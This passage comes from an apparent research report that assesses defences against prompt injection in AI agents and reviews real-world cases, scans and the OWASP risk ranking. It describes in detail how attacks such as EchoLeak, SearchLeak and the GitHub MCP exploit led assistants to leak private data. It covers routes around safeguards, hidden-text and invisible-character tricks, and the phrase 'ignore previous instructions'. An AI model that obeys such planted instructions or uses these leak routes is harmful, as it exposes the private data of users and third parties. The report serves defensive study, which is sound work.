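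In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion about the same. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each request, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most attacks, and Progent lowered the success rate against it from 6.8% to 0.5%.

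FIDES reduced task completion more. AgentDojo's forged note succeeded 152 times against a basic GPT-4o agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on, after Costa and colleagues had removed misjudged cases by hand. On average across AgentDojo's four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. The researchers report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but they held that basic agent to the same policies, under which it completed only 42%. With the o1 reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16%.

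Many of those failures were intentional. AgentDojo's banking tasks often require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

All of these tests used fixed attacks. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published the MetaPI tests, which use harder tasks and attacks that a language model revised for up to 12 rounds. These are the results for AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks across simulated apps, with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the agent:

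| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tokens compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.0× |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% | 1.13× |
| DRIFT, which generates rules and isolates injected text | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

CaMeL was the only defence in the table to block every attack, but its agent completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended one. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, it completed none, so CaMeL's 0% attack success rate there is meaningless. The researchers add that problems delivering the injected text also affected the CaMeL runs, which may make CaMeL look more secure than it is.

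The two prompt-level defences at least halved attack success on AppWorld and added little overhead, but the attack search ran for only 12 rounds. When Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries, neither defence reduced attack success much on most models.

CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on whether the agent can plan its work in advance. At a command line, an agent usually has to see the result of one command before choosing the next. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks required the agent to look at data before it could decide what to do, compared with more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. CaMeL suits scoring job applications, where the steps are the same for each CV, but not dealing with whatever mail has arrived overnight, where the right steps depend on what the mail contains.

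The quality of the rules also matters. In a rerun of Progent on AgentDojo with handwritten rules, *Bounded Agents* reports no successful attacks, and the agent still completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks under attack. *INFUSE* reports that neither of its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent to agents that run shell commands clearly reduced attack success, and that Progent reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. This may be partly because one shell tool can do almost anything, so restricting which tools the agent may call achieves little. *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to these adaptations.

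An outside control can also seem useless if the test is too easy. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that checks tool calls, using 20 AgentDojo banking cases and two current models. The standard attack never succeeded even without a defence, so the gateway could not lower the success rate. Its strict list of approved payees blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. The gateway did block seven tool calls that the models made in the attacker's interest, although none would have completed the attack. With spotlighting, successful attacks on one model rose from zero to two out of 20, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

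### An adaptive test of Progent

Progent's developers adapted attacks to their system, targeting the language model that writes the rules, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% with GPT-4o. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test on a weaker open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and paired them with every attacker's goal. The standard attack was the usual forged note. The adapted attack described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping that the model writing the rules would add the permission. The researchers ran the whole test three times:

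| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and adapting the attack did not raise the average. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Progent would withstand the kind of search that defeated 12 earlier defences. The adapted attack was a single handwritten template, which the researchers did not revise after seeing how the system responded. They think its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low success rate could be due as much to the attack's wording as to Progent.

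The office tasks add almost no information, because the attacks failed there even without Progent. Excluding those tasks, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. In banking, the adapted attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one, but with 72 cases the difference is only about one success per run.

With Progent on, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers used the same small model to write the rules as to run the agent, so a better model for writing the rules might reduce the loss. They work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of this kind and so has an interest in a good result, though they are frank about the limits of the test.

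An attacker might also get around Progent by using only actions that the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues did not test this, and they did not try gradient search.

### What these controls leave open

Labels protect a system only if they are correct. CaMeL treats the recruiter's own request as trusted, so if a recruiter pastes an applicant's covering letter into the request, the planning model receives the letter as trusted text. Developers can also forget to label a source. Narisetty and colleagues report that the available version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a new tool that reads web pages could open a gap without causing a visible error. Labelling can also take a lot of work. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a test of attacks that tamper with an agent's task, the researchers had to write CaMeL policies for their own actions and set trust labels for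 the separate fields of each tool result.

Rules can be flawed even when the labels are correct. Damianakis and Psounis warn that steps CaMeL permits individually may be harmful in combination. For example, one rule might let the assistant save interview notes to a shared folder, and another might let it send files from that folder to applicants. CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time. According to *CaMeLoT*, they can't set requirements for the order of events, such as a rule that nobody receives a job offer before the company has checked their references.

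An agent can leak information without sending any confidential data. Suppose a program reads a candidate's confidential file, stops with an error if the file mentions a criminal record, and otherwise sends an acknowledgement to an outsider. The acknowledgement contains nothing secret, but its arrival or absence lets the outsider infer whether the file mentions a criminal record. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this kind, known as side channels, against their own system. FIDES doesn't prevent them either. Costa and colleagues explain that once the agent had read anything confidential, complete protection would require blocking almost every call whose effects an outsider could see.

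None of these systems guarantees that the text an agent writes is accurate. If the recruiter asks for a summary of a CV, a hidden line in the CV can make the summary more favourable, and the monitor has no suspicious tool call to block. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from its aims, and Shi and colleagues do the same for Progent. The summary can cause harm if a manager relies on it to hire someone, or if another agent reads it and follows instructions the attacker put in it.

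### Human approval

Most of these designs leave a decision to a person when the software cannot make it. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an unfamiliar recipient, Progent can send requests for new permissions to a reviewer, and the Rule of Two calls for supervision when an agent has all three risky properties.

Human approval works well if the attack looks wrong on the screen. A recruiter asked to send 200 CVs to an unknown address will probably refuse. A false score is harder to spot. Suppose the assistant asks the recruiter to approve 200 invitations a month, and an injection caused one of them. That request shows a name and a score of 9, like many of the others, so the recruiter can find it only by reading the CVs, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

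Some harmful content is invisible to the person approving it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can make an agent hide stolen data in an email as characters that do not appear on screen. They also describe a coding agent that avoids an approval step by adding a malicious package's name to a program, so that the developer might install it when the program fails to run.

People who review requests also get tired. Willison worries that users who see constant requests will start approving all of them, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged. Asking less often should help, and in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the proposed rule changes added permissions and therefore needed approval. But a reviewer in an experiment is probably more alert than an employee handling their hundredth request of the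 day, so the finding that no attacks succeeded with human review is likely optimistic.

Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customers' records and drafts a reply. A person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records, and they could still leak by another route. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

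### Use in late 2026

Large AI companies and some government agencies now recommend controls outside the model. In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI tells companies to prevent untrusted content from authorising sensitive actions, and says of a coding agent that "instructions alone are a weak defense". It recommends separate permission checks at each system the agent uses and short-lived credentials limited to one task.

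Simple versions are already common in coding tools. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex runs tasks by default in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer or the network. Anthropic's Claude Code is read-only by default and needs the user's permission to write. These measures restrict what a deceived agent can do, but they do not track an applicant's text through the system as CaMeL does.

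There is much less public evidence that companies use full information-flow tracking. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, and Shi and colleagues have connected Progent to widely used agent software such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Developers can therefore try these systems, but there seem to be no published figures on how many companies run them. CaMeL is probably the hardest to adopt, because a company has to rebuild its agent around the interpreter and then maintain the policies.

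A recruiting department can get part of the protection with ordinary account permissions. It can run the model that reads CVs under an account with no access to mail or to other candidates' files, and have separate software send a fixed invitation once a recruiter has looked at the CV.

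## Observation of deployed systems: case reports and scans

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from case reports and scans. A case report describes how someone manipulated a particular product. It can prove that an attack was possible and explain what caused it. A scan searches a large collection of web pages or software for planted instructions. It counts attempts but usually can't show whether any model followed them. Neither shows how often companies are harmed.

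Security researchers, not criminals, produced most of the best-known cases, as SC Media pointed out in August 2026. These five differ in how the attacker's text reached the model and how data could get out:

| Case | Where the planted text arrived | How data could leave | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | The address of an image in the assistant's answer | Researchers |
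| GitHub MCP, 2025 | A public bug report | A public proposal to change some code | Researchers |
| Gemini and Google Calendar, 2026 | A meeting invitation | A new calendar entry | Researchers |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | A link that the user clicked | The address of an image in the assistant's answer | Researchers |
| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | An error message | A report sent by the user's own agent | The cloud provider |

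### Two leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. It can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Ravia's team at the security company Aim found a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) that let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email, even though Copilot could not send email itself.

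The researchers had to get past four safeguards:

1. A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format.
3. The browser would load images only from approved domains. One approved Teams service would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.
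4. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email asked the recipient not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

The stolen data travelled in the address of an image, which the browser requested automatically. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and did not have to open the email or click on anything. To make retrieval likely, the researchers wrote a long message with sections on common subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each.

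*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before anyone published the details. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This statement is better evidence than an absence of complaints, because Microsoft runs the servers and could presumably search their records, whereas the attack would have looked to an employee like a broken image.

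Reddy and Gujral suggest that Microsoft could have blocked EchoLeak by marking external text and telling the model not to follow commands in it. This is a form of spotlighting, a defense that Nasr and colleagues later defeated on most of the models they tested. Aim's researchers had already adapted their attack to four safeguards, so a fifth that relied on prompt wording would probably have delayed them rather than stopped them. The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe did not depend on prompt wording. Microsoft began to strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from external content, and reportedly let companies restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

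A year later, the data security company Varonis found another leak in the enterprise version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot's search page accepted a query as part of its web address, so an attacker could put a complete prompt in a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot would carry out the prompt as soon as an employee clicked the link.

This route made some of the usual defences irrelevant. The attacker's text arrived in place of the employee's request, so software that marks documents as untrusted would not have marked it. Training the model on an instruction hierarchy would not have helped either, because the text would have had the same priority as a real request from the employee.

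Two safeguards outside the model also failed. Copilot converted web code in its answers into harmless text only after it had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. The list of approved domains included Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address, so Bing relayed the data to the attacker.

Varonis demonstrated the attack by extracting an email's subject line, which can be enough to steal a login code. The same method could reach anything the employee could search, including salary files and meeting notes. Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft has patched it, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports that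 there was no evidence of active exploitation when Varonis published its findings.

SearchLeak reused ideas from two earlier attacks. Like EchoLeak, it hid data in an image request and sent it through an approved Microsoft service. Its entry point came from Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Varonis had published in January 2026. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers and that Microsoft had fixed it. Varonis was surprised to find the same entry point working in enterprise search. Reprompt had also bypassed a check against data leaks. The check covered only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice.

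The Copilot cases show that controls outside the model work only if their developers leave no gaps. Microsoft's list of approved domains had at least two. These gaps are still easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow planted text, because once Microsoft stops a service from fetching arbitrary addresses, an attacker cannot reopen that route by rewording the email.

An assistant can also leak data without any tool for sending it. If the recruiter's assistant displays its answers in a browser that loads outside images, a hidden line in a CV could make it leak another candidate's details even after the company has removed its access to outgoing mail. Other display software creates similar risks. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an instruction in one spreadsheet cell made a command-line assistant print a special sequence of characters. The Mac's terminal program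 interpreted the sequence and sent a network request containing data from other rows.

### Leaks through ordinary features

Some attacks don't require a flaw in the display software because the agent already has a legitimate way to publish information. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, lets agents read and change a user's projects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Anyone can post a bug report on a public project, but only people with permission can see private projects.

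Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test on a demonstration account with public and private repositories. The researchers posted an issue containing a prompt injection to the public repository, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at that repository's open issues. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request. The leaked information included the names of private repositories, the account holder's salary and a plan to move to South America.

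Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful requests, and as a second safeguard the application asked the user by default to confirm each tool call. The training failed against what Invariant Labs calls a relatively simple injection. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that users could avoid the problem by checking these requests carefully. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though its demonstration does not measure how many.

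GitHub's software carried out requests from an agent that the user had authorised, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem, and recommends software that restricts an agent to one project per session. Invariant Labs sells such software, but the recommendation is an ordinary use of least privilege. A user can get some of the same protection by giving the agent access to fewer projects.

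In August 2025, after the demonstration, GitHub began scanning what agents send to public projects and blocking exposed passwords and keys. This scan would not have stopped the demonstration, which exposed a salary. That December, GitHub introduced an optional Lockdown mode and began cleaning incoming content by default. According to GitHub, an agent in Lockdown mode that reads a public project sees only contributions from people who have permission to change the code. This would have hidden the planted report, but it also hides honest reports from strangers, which are a large part of why projects accept public bug reports.

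Lockdown mode later turned out to have a flaw too. When several people shared one server, the software ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the first user's credentials, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities.

Google's Gemini assistant leaked calendar data in a similar way. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security put an instruction in the description of a meeting invitation. The instruction took effect only when the user asked an innocent question about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the sender of the invitation could read the new event.

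Google Calendar's privacy settings would normally have kept the sender from seeing the private meetings, but they did not stop Gemini, which had the user's permissions, from copying the details to a place the sender could see. This is an example of the confused deputy problem in a working product. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an attacker's instruction was planted in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot saved the instruction in its long-term memory, where it affected later conversations. Deleting the document would not remove the instruction. Labelling text by its source would not necessarily help either, because software that treats the assistant's memory as trusted would no longer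 record where the instruction came from.

The 2025 cases involved models that are now old, and newer ones would probably resist some of the same injected text. The routes by which data leaked depend less on the model, since an agent that can read private projects and write to public ones can still move data from one to the other after a model upgrade.

### Injections from a supplier

In December 2026 the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that it had sent prompts to customers' agents as a security measure. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had been using the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when several services began to return errors. Some of the responses contained a long English text addressed to the developer's AI agent. It requested the user's login name and email address, the computer's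 public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and list of tools.

Alibaba Cloud said that frequent requests from the agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it wanted the details only for security. The case is therefore neither a research demonstration nor a known crime. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer later triggered the text with a single request. One other user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer supplied none of the details, and there is no evidence that any agent did, though Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. It has promised to stop returning requests for such details as prompts.

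The developer checked that the response came through a secure connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. That is good evidence of where the text came from, but it does not make the instructions safe to follow. A company that labels everything from its cloud provider as trusted would have exempted this text from the controls meant for emails from strangers.

A company can also lose control of its own instructions. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes an attack by researchers at the security company Codewall on Lilli, an assistant used by more than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey. They found a SQL injection flaw, a long-known type of vulnerability. McKinsey's developers had applied the standard protection to values but had inserted field names directly into the database commands.

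The same database held Lilli's system prompts, and Codewall gained write access to it. An attacker could have rewritten the rules for every user with one command, without altering the model or giving it a hostile document. McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them. An outside investigation found no evidence that the researchers or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Codewall sells automated attacks of this kind, and the analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks its account overstates what it demonstrated. Even so, anyone who gains write access to the place where a company stores its rules as ordinary text can change those rules.

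### Hidden instructions in court filings

In two court cases, judges or their staff found instructions to AI systems in the documents. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes one of them, Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, in Connecticut. A claimant without a lawyer hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling as a mistake to be corrected in his favour. An interview with the security specialist Łukasz Nowatowski in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita dates the case to August 2026 and gives the size of the hidden type as 3 points, about a quarter of the usual height.

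The court said it did not use AI to review filings, so the text could not have influenced its decision. It still treated the attempt as serious misconduct and withdrew the claimant's right to file documents electronically. Smith argues that the court's practice is irrelevant because the text could have affected any reader's software. The most likely victim is the opposing lawyer, who may ask an AI tool to summarise a long filing before reading it.

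In the Brazilian case, a petition contained an instruction for AI to contest it superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other commands the AI received. The court's system flagged and blocked the instruction. Rzeczpospolita reports that the court fined two lawyers the equivalent of about $16,000, and that they deny inserting the text. Smith and Nowatowski both describe the court's AI as the target, but the instruction could also have been meant for the opposing lawyers' software, since contesting a petition is normally the other side's job.

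Neither attempt is known to have changed a decision. Both were crude, which made them easy to recognise once somebody looked. Nowatowski recommends copying a document's full text into a plain text editor and searching for sentences addressed to an assistant. Copying the text would reveal white or tiny type, but the search would miss an instruction like EchoLeak's, which addressed the human reader and never mentioned AI. Smith reports that providers of legal AI tools treat uploaded documents as untrusted and admit that no system can certify a document as free of injections.

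Courts have an advantage over most targets because they know who filed each document and can impose penalties. A recruiting department also knows whose CV it is reading and can reject an applicant who plants instructions. Someone who plants instructions in an anonymous web page risks much less.

### Criminal use and missing incidents

Criminals have shown interest in prompt injection, but there is little public evidence of their results. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes a scam page that Unit 42 researchers found on the open web. The page, which the security company Proofpoint also cites, contained prompts in its code meant to persuade automated advertising reviewers to approve it. This shows that a fraudster made a real attempt, but not whether it deceived a reviewer.

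Proofpoint has also seen criminals develop injection tools and advertise them on closed forums. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that some are available by subscription. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect customers, but they are weak evidence that the tools work, particularly in a market full of fraudsters.

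According to SC Media, prompt injection had caused no widely known, enterprise-scale disaster by August 2026. This is some evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks but much weaker evidence against quiet ones, because the successful attacks described above produced a normal-looking answer, an image that failed to load or an extra calendar entry. Nowatowski points out that a company may start looking for a cause only after its data has leaked, and it may then have no reason to publish what it finds.

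Suppose that victims notice 10% of successful attacks and make 20% of those public. Both numbers are invented. Each successful attack then has a 2% chance of becoming known, and the chance that the public hears about none of n attacks is

0.98^n

If 34 attacks had succeeded, there would still be about a 50% chance that none were reported. That chance would fall below 5% only with roughly 150 successful attacks. Collections of reported incidents, such as the one kept by the security organisation OWASP, also miss attacks that go unreported.

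The published cases are also a biased sample of products. Researchers prefer well-known targets, and some vendors pay for reports or have staff to handle them. Microsoft's repeated appearance does not show that Copilot is less secure than, for example, a small company's recruiting assistant that has the same flaws but that nobody has examined.

### Google's scan of the public web

Scans avoid some of this bias because they don't depend on a victim noticing an attack. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of planted instructions in Common Crawl. This public archive stores copies of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, including blogs, forums and comments, but leaves out most social media and pages that require a login.

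Google's researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". Google's Gemini model then classified the text on each page as suspicious or as belonging there, and people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most initial matches were harmless, often from articles explaining prompt injection. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one page in 100,000 would produce 25,000 false alarms in an archive of 2.5 billion pages.

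Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some authors wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other instructions were meant to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources.

Google classed a smaller group as malicious. These instructions told the assistant to send data elsewhere or delete the user's files. The attempts to steal data were few and unsophisticated, and at least one seemed to be the site owner's experiment. Google did not find significant numbers of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

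The number of malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not report the counts, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Chance could easily explain an increase from 25 pages to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300 if the pages were independent. They may not be, because one person or program can add the same text to many sites. Changes in which pages the archive collected could also affect the count.

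Google's search method probably made attackers look less skilled than they are. It began with popular phrases, so it was most likely to find attackers who copied them. EchoLeak's email didn't mention AI and read like ordinary instructions to an employee. The same text on a web page could have passed through Google's first filter. Google acknowledges that its method may miss unusual wording, but this weakens the conclusion about skill more than the count of crude attempts.

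Scans of the public web also miss many targeted attacks. Someone who wants one company's files can email an employee, send an invitation or submit a CV, and none of these would appear in the archive. In the CV study that Kingery reported, about 1% of CVs contained hidden text. Applicants have reason to expect that software will read their CVs, whereas most website owners gain little by planting instructions. A recruiting department that relied on the figures for web pages would therefore badly underestimate its exposure.

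Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents gain abilities and criminals automate their work. The forecast is reasonable, but the 32% rise supports it only modestly. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples of indirect prompt injection from live websites in the same week. These examples confirm that people are planting such instructions, but they do not show how often agents follow them.

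### Scans of software for agents

Attackers can also plant instructions in the tools that companies install. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, two large libraries of conventional software packages, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. An MCP server gives an agent access to tools or data. A skill is a set of written instructions for doing a particular task, sometimes with programs attached.

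Ox reported how often two kinds of problem appeared among the components it flagged as suspicious:

| Flagged components | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Code that runs on installation or loading |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Agent skills | 26% | 0% |

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's usage description for the model. This can be more dangerous than hiding them in a document, because vendors' published rankings of instruction sources give most tool descriptions high authority. If a recruiting department connects its assistant to a poisoned calendar tool, the attacker's text appears next to the company's own instructions.

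The percentages cover only flagged components, so they do not mean that about a quarter of all skills are hostile. If Ox had examined 10,000 MCP servers and flagged 500, for example, 22% of those flagged would be 110 servers, or 1.1% of the total. The figures also count a component that nobody has installed the same as one with a million users. Ox sells security products and benefits from alarming results, so its choice of what to flag matters a great deal.

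Another scan shows how much the threshold can change the result. Snyk, which also sells security products, examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public collection. It reported critical security issues in 534 of them, or 13.4%. It confirmed 76 through human review, or 1.9% of all those examined.

Skills are particularly hard to classify because they consist largely of instructions meant for the agent to follow. Ox found that 44% of flagged skills contained instructions to send data out, a larger share than it classed as prompt injection or tool poisoning. But a skill that books meetings or files expense claims may be meant to send data. Whether the instruction is an attack depends on what the user agreed to when installing the skill, which can't be determined by scanning the text alone.

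Reading a skill before installing it helps only if the reader can see everything in it. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an attacker added invisible characters to a legitimate skill that gave computer security advice. A person opening the file saw only the original advice, but Claude also received an instruction to run the attacker's command.

Ox reported that 82% of the hostile MCP servers it found were already malicious in the first version it observed, so checking for later changes would not have caught them. It also reported that 67% of the servers ran on computers controlled by their publishers, so customers could not inspect the code or tell whether it had changed. For those tools, a company has to rely on the publisher's identity and on limits to what its own agent can do, but Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm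 packages.

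## Expert judgement: surveys and official guidance on the remaining risk

Nobody can yet calculate how often prompt injection harms companies, so many companies rely on the judgement of security specialists and government agencies. These experts largely agree that some attacks will succeed and that companies should plan for them. They have less evidence about how much damage the attacks are doing now.

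### How OWASP made its ranking

The best-known expert ranking is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Prompt injection ranks first in the third edition, published in August 2026, as it did in the previous two. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new and old positions. The examples in the last column apply each risk to the recruiter's assistant.

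| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A hidden line in a CV changes the score |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply includes another candidate's phone number |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can delete mail, though it only needs to read it |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The company installs a calendar tool that someone has tampered with |
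| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the examples used to train the scoring model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One document sets off thousands of paid calls to the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A summary credits an applicant with a degree they never claimed |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | An applicant obtains the scoring criteria |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search returns files belonging to another client |
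| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The browser loads an image from an address the model wrote |

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' votes. For this edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort.

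The vote counted for 75% of the result and the incidents for 25%. The project leaders' reason was that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). In OWASP's announcement of the new edition (2026), Wilson describes the exercise as a test of the community's expertise against real incidents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone.

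A simple weighted average of ranks would probably not have put it first either. Suppose prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents, the highest place outside the top ten. Its average rank would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A risk that came second in both the vote and the incident data would have an average rank of 2 and finish ahead of prompt injection. Sensitive information disclosure may be such a risk, since Invicti describes it as the one entry where the vote and the incidents fully agree. OWASP may have used the size of each risk's vote instead of its rank, in which case voters must have favoured prompt injection by a wide margin.

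The hundreds of specialists who contributed to the vote were also self-selected, and people who work on prompt injection every day may be more likely to take part. Some of the project's sponsors and supporters sell AI security products. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what engaged specialists worry about, but it does not measure the probability of an attack or how much worse the first risk is than the second.

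### Why so few incidents appear in the records

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. The gap could also arise because specialists overestimate how many people are attempting such attacks, victims fail to notice them, or the records list them under other names.

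Each explanation affects a different part of the same calculation:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices and publishes × share classified as prompt injection

With invented numbers, all four explanations can produce the same ten records:

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed and published | Classified as injection | Records | Successful attacks |
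|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| Few attackers | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| Poor detection | 100,000 | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Misclassification | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 10 | 1,000 |

The first two rows have the same number of successful attacks, but cutting the security budget would affect a company differently in each case. The cut would be dangerous if strong defences are keeping the number down, but if there are few attackers, it might make no difference until more appear.

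Some evidence supports OWASP's explanation. Recent models resist most copied attacks, and copied phrases made up much of what Google found when it scanned the web. However, data leaks are common in the incident records even though companies also work hard to prevent them. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with defences strong enough to keep prompt injection out of the top ten. The explanation is also difficult to test, because a high count would have confirmed the danger and OWASP attributes a low count to efforts to prevent attacks. Companies' logs of blocked attacks could help settle the matter, but few companies publish them.

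Google's scan found only a few crude attempts to steal data, which is also some evidence that there are few serious attackers. Criminals may still find it easier to steal passwords. Even if that is right, a low count for 2026 is a poor forecast for later years, when more agents will be able to spend money and change records.

Poor detection almost certainly explains part of the gap, since an attack like EchoLeak leaves little for the victim to notice. Vulnerability databases also record flaws rather than attacks, so EchoLeak would have one entry however many victims it had. An attack like the GitHub demonstration might never get an entry, because it exploited no bug in the usual sense.

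Misclassification is also likely because OWASP's categories overlap. EchoLeak began with instructions planted in an email, which is prompt injection. It exposed confidential data, which is information disclosure, and the data left through an automatically loaded image, which the 2026 list covers under improper output handling. A classifier limited to one category could reasonably pick any of the three. A hidden line that raises an applicant's score could be classified as misinformation if the only visible result is a wrong number. Another 1,075 of the collected records, or 14%, were too vague to classify.

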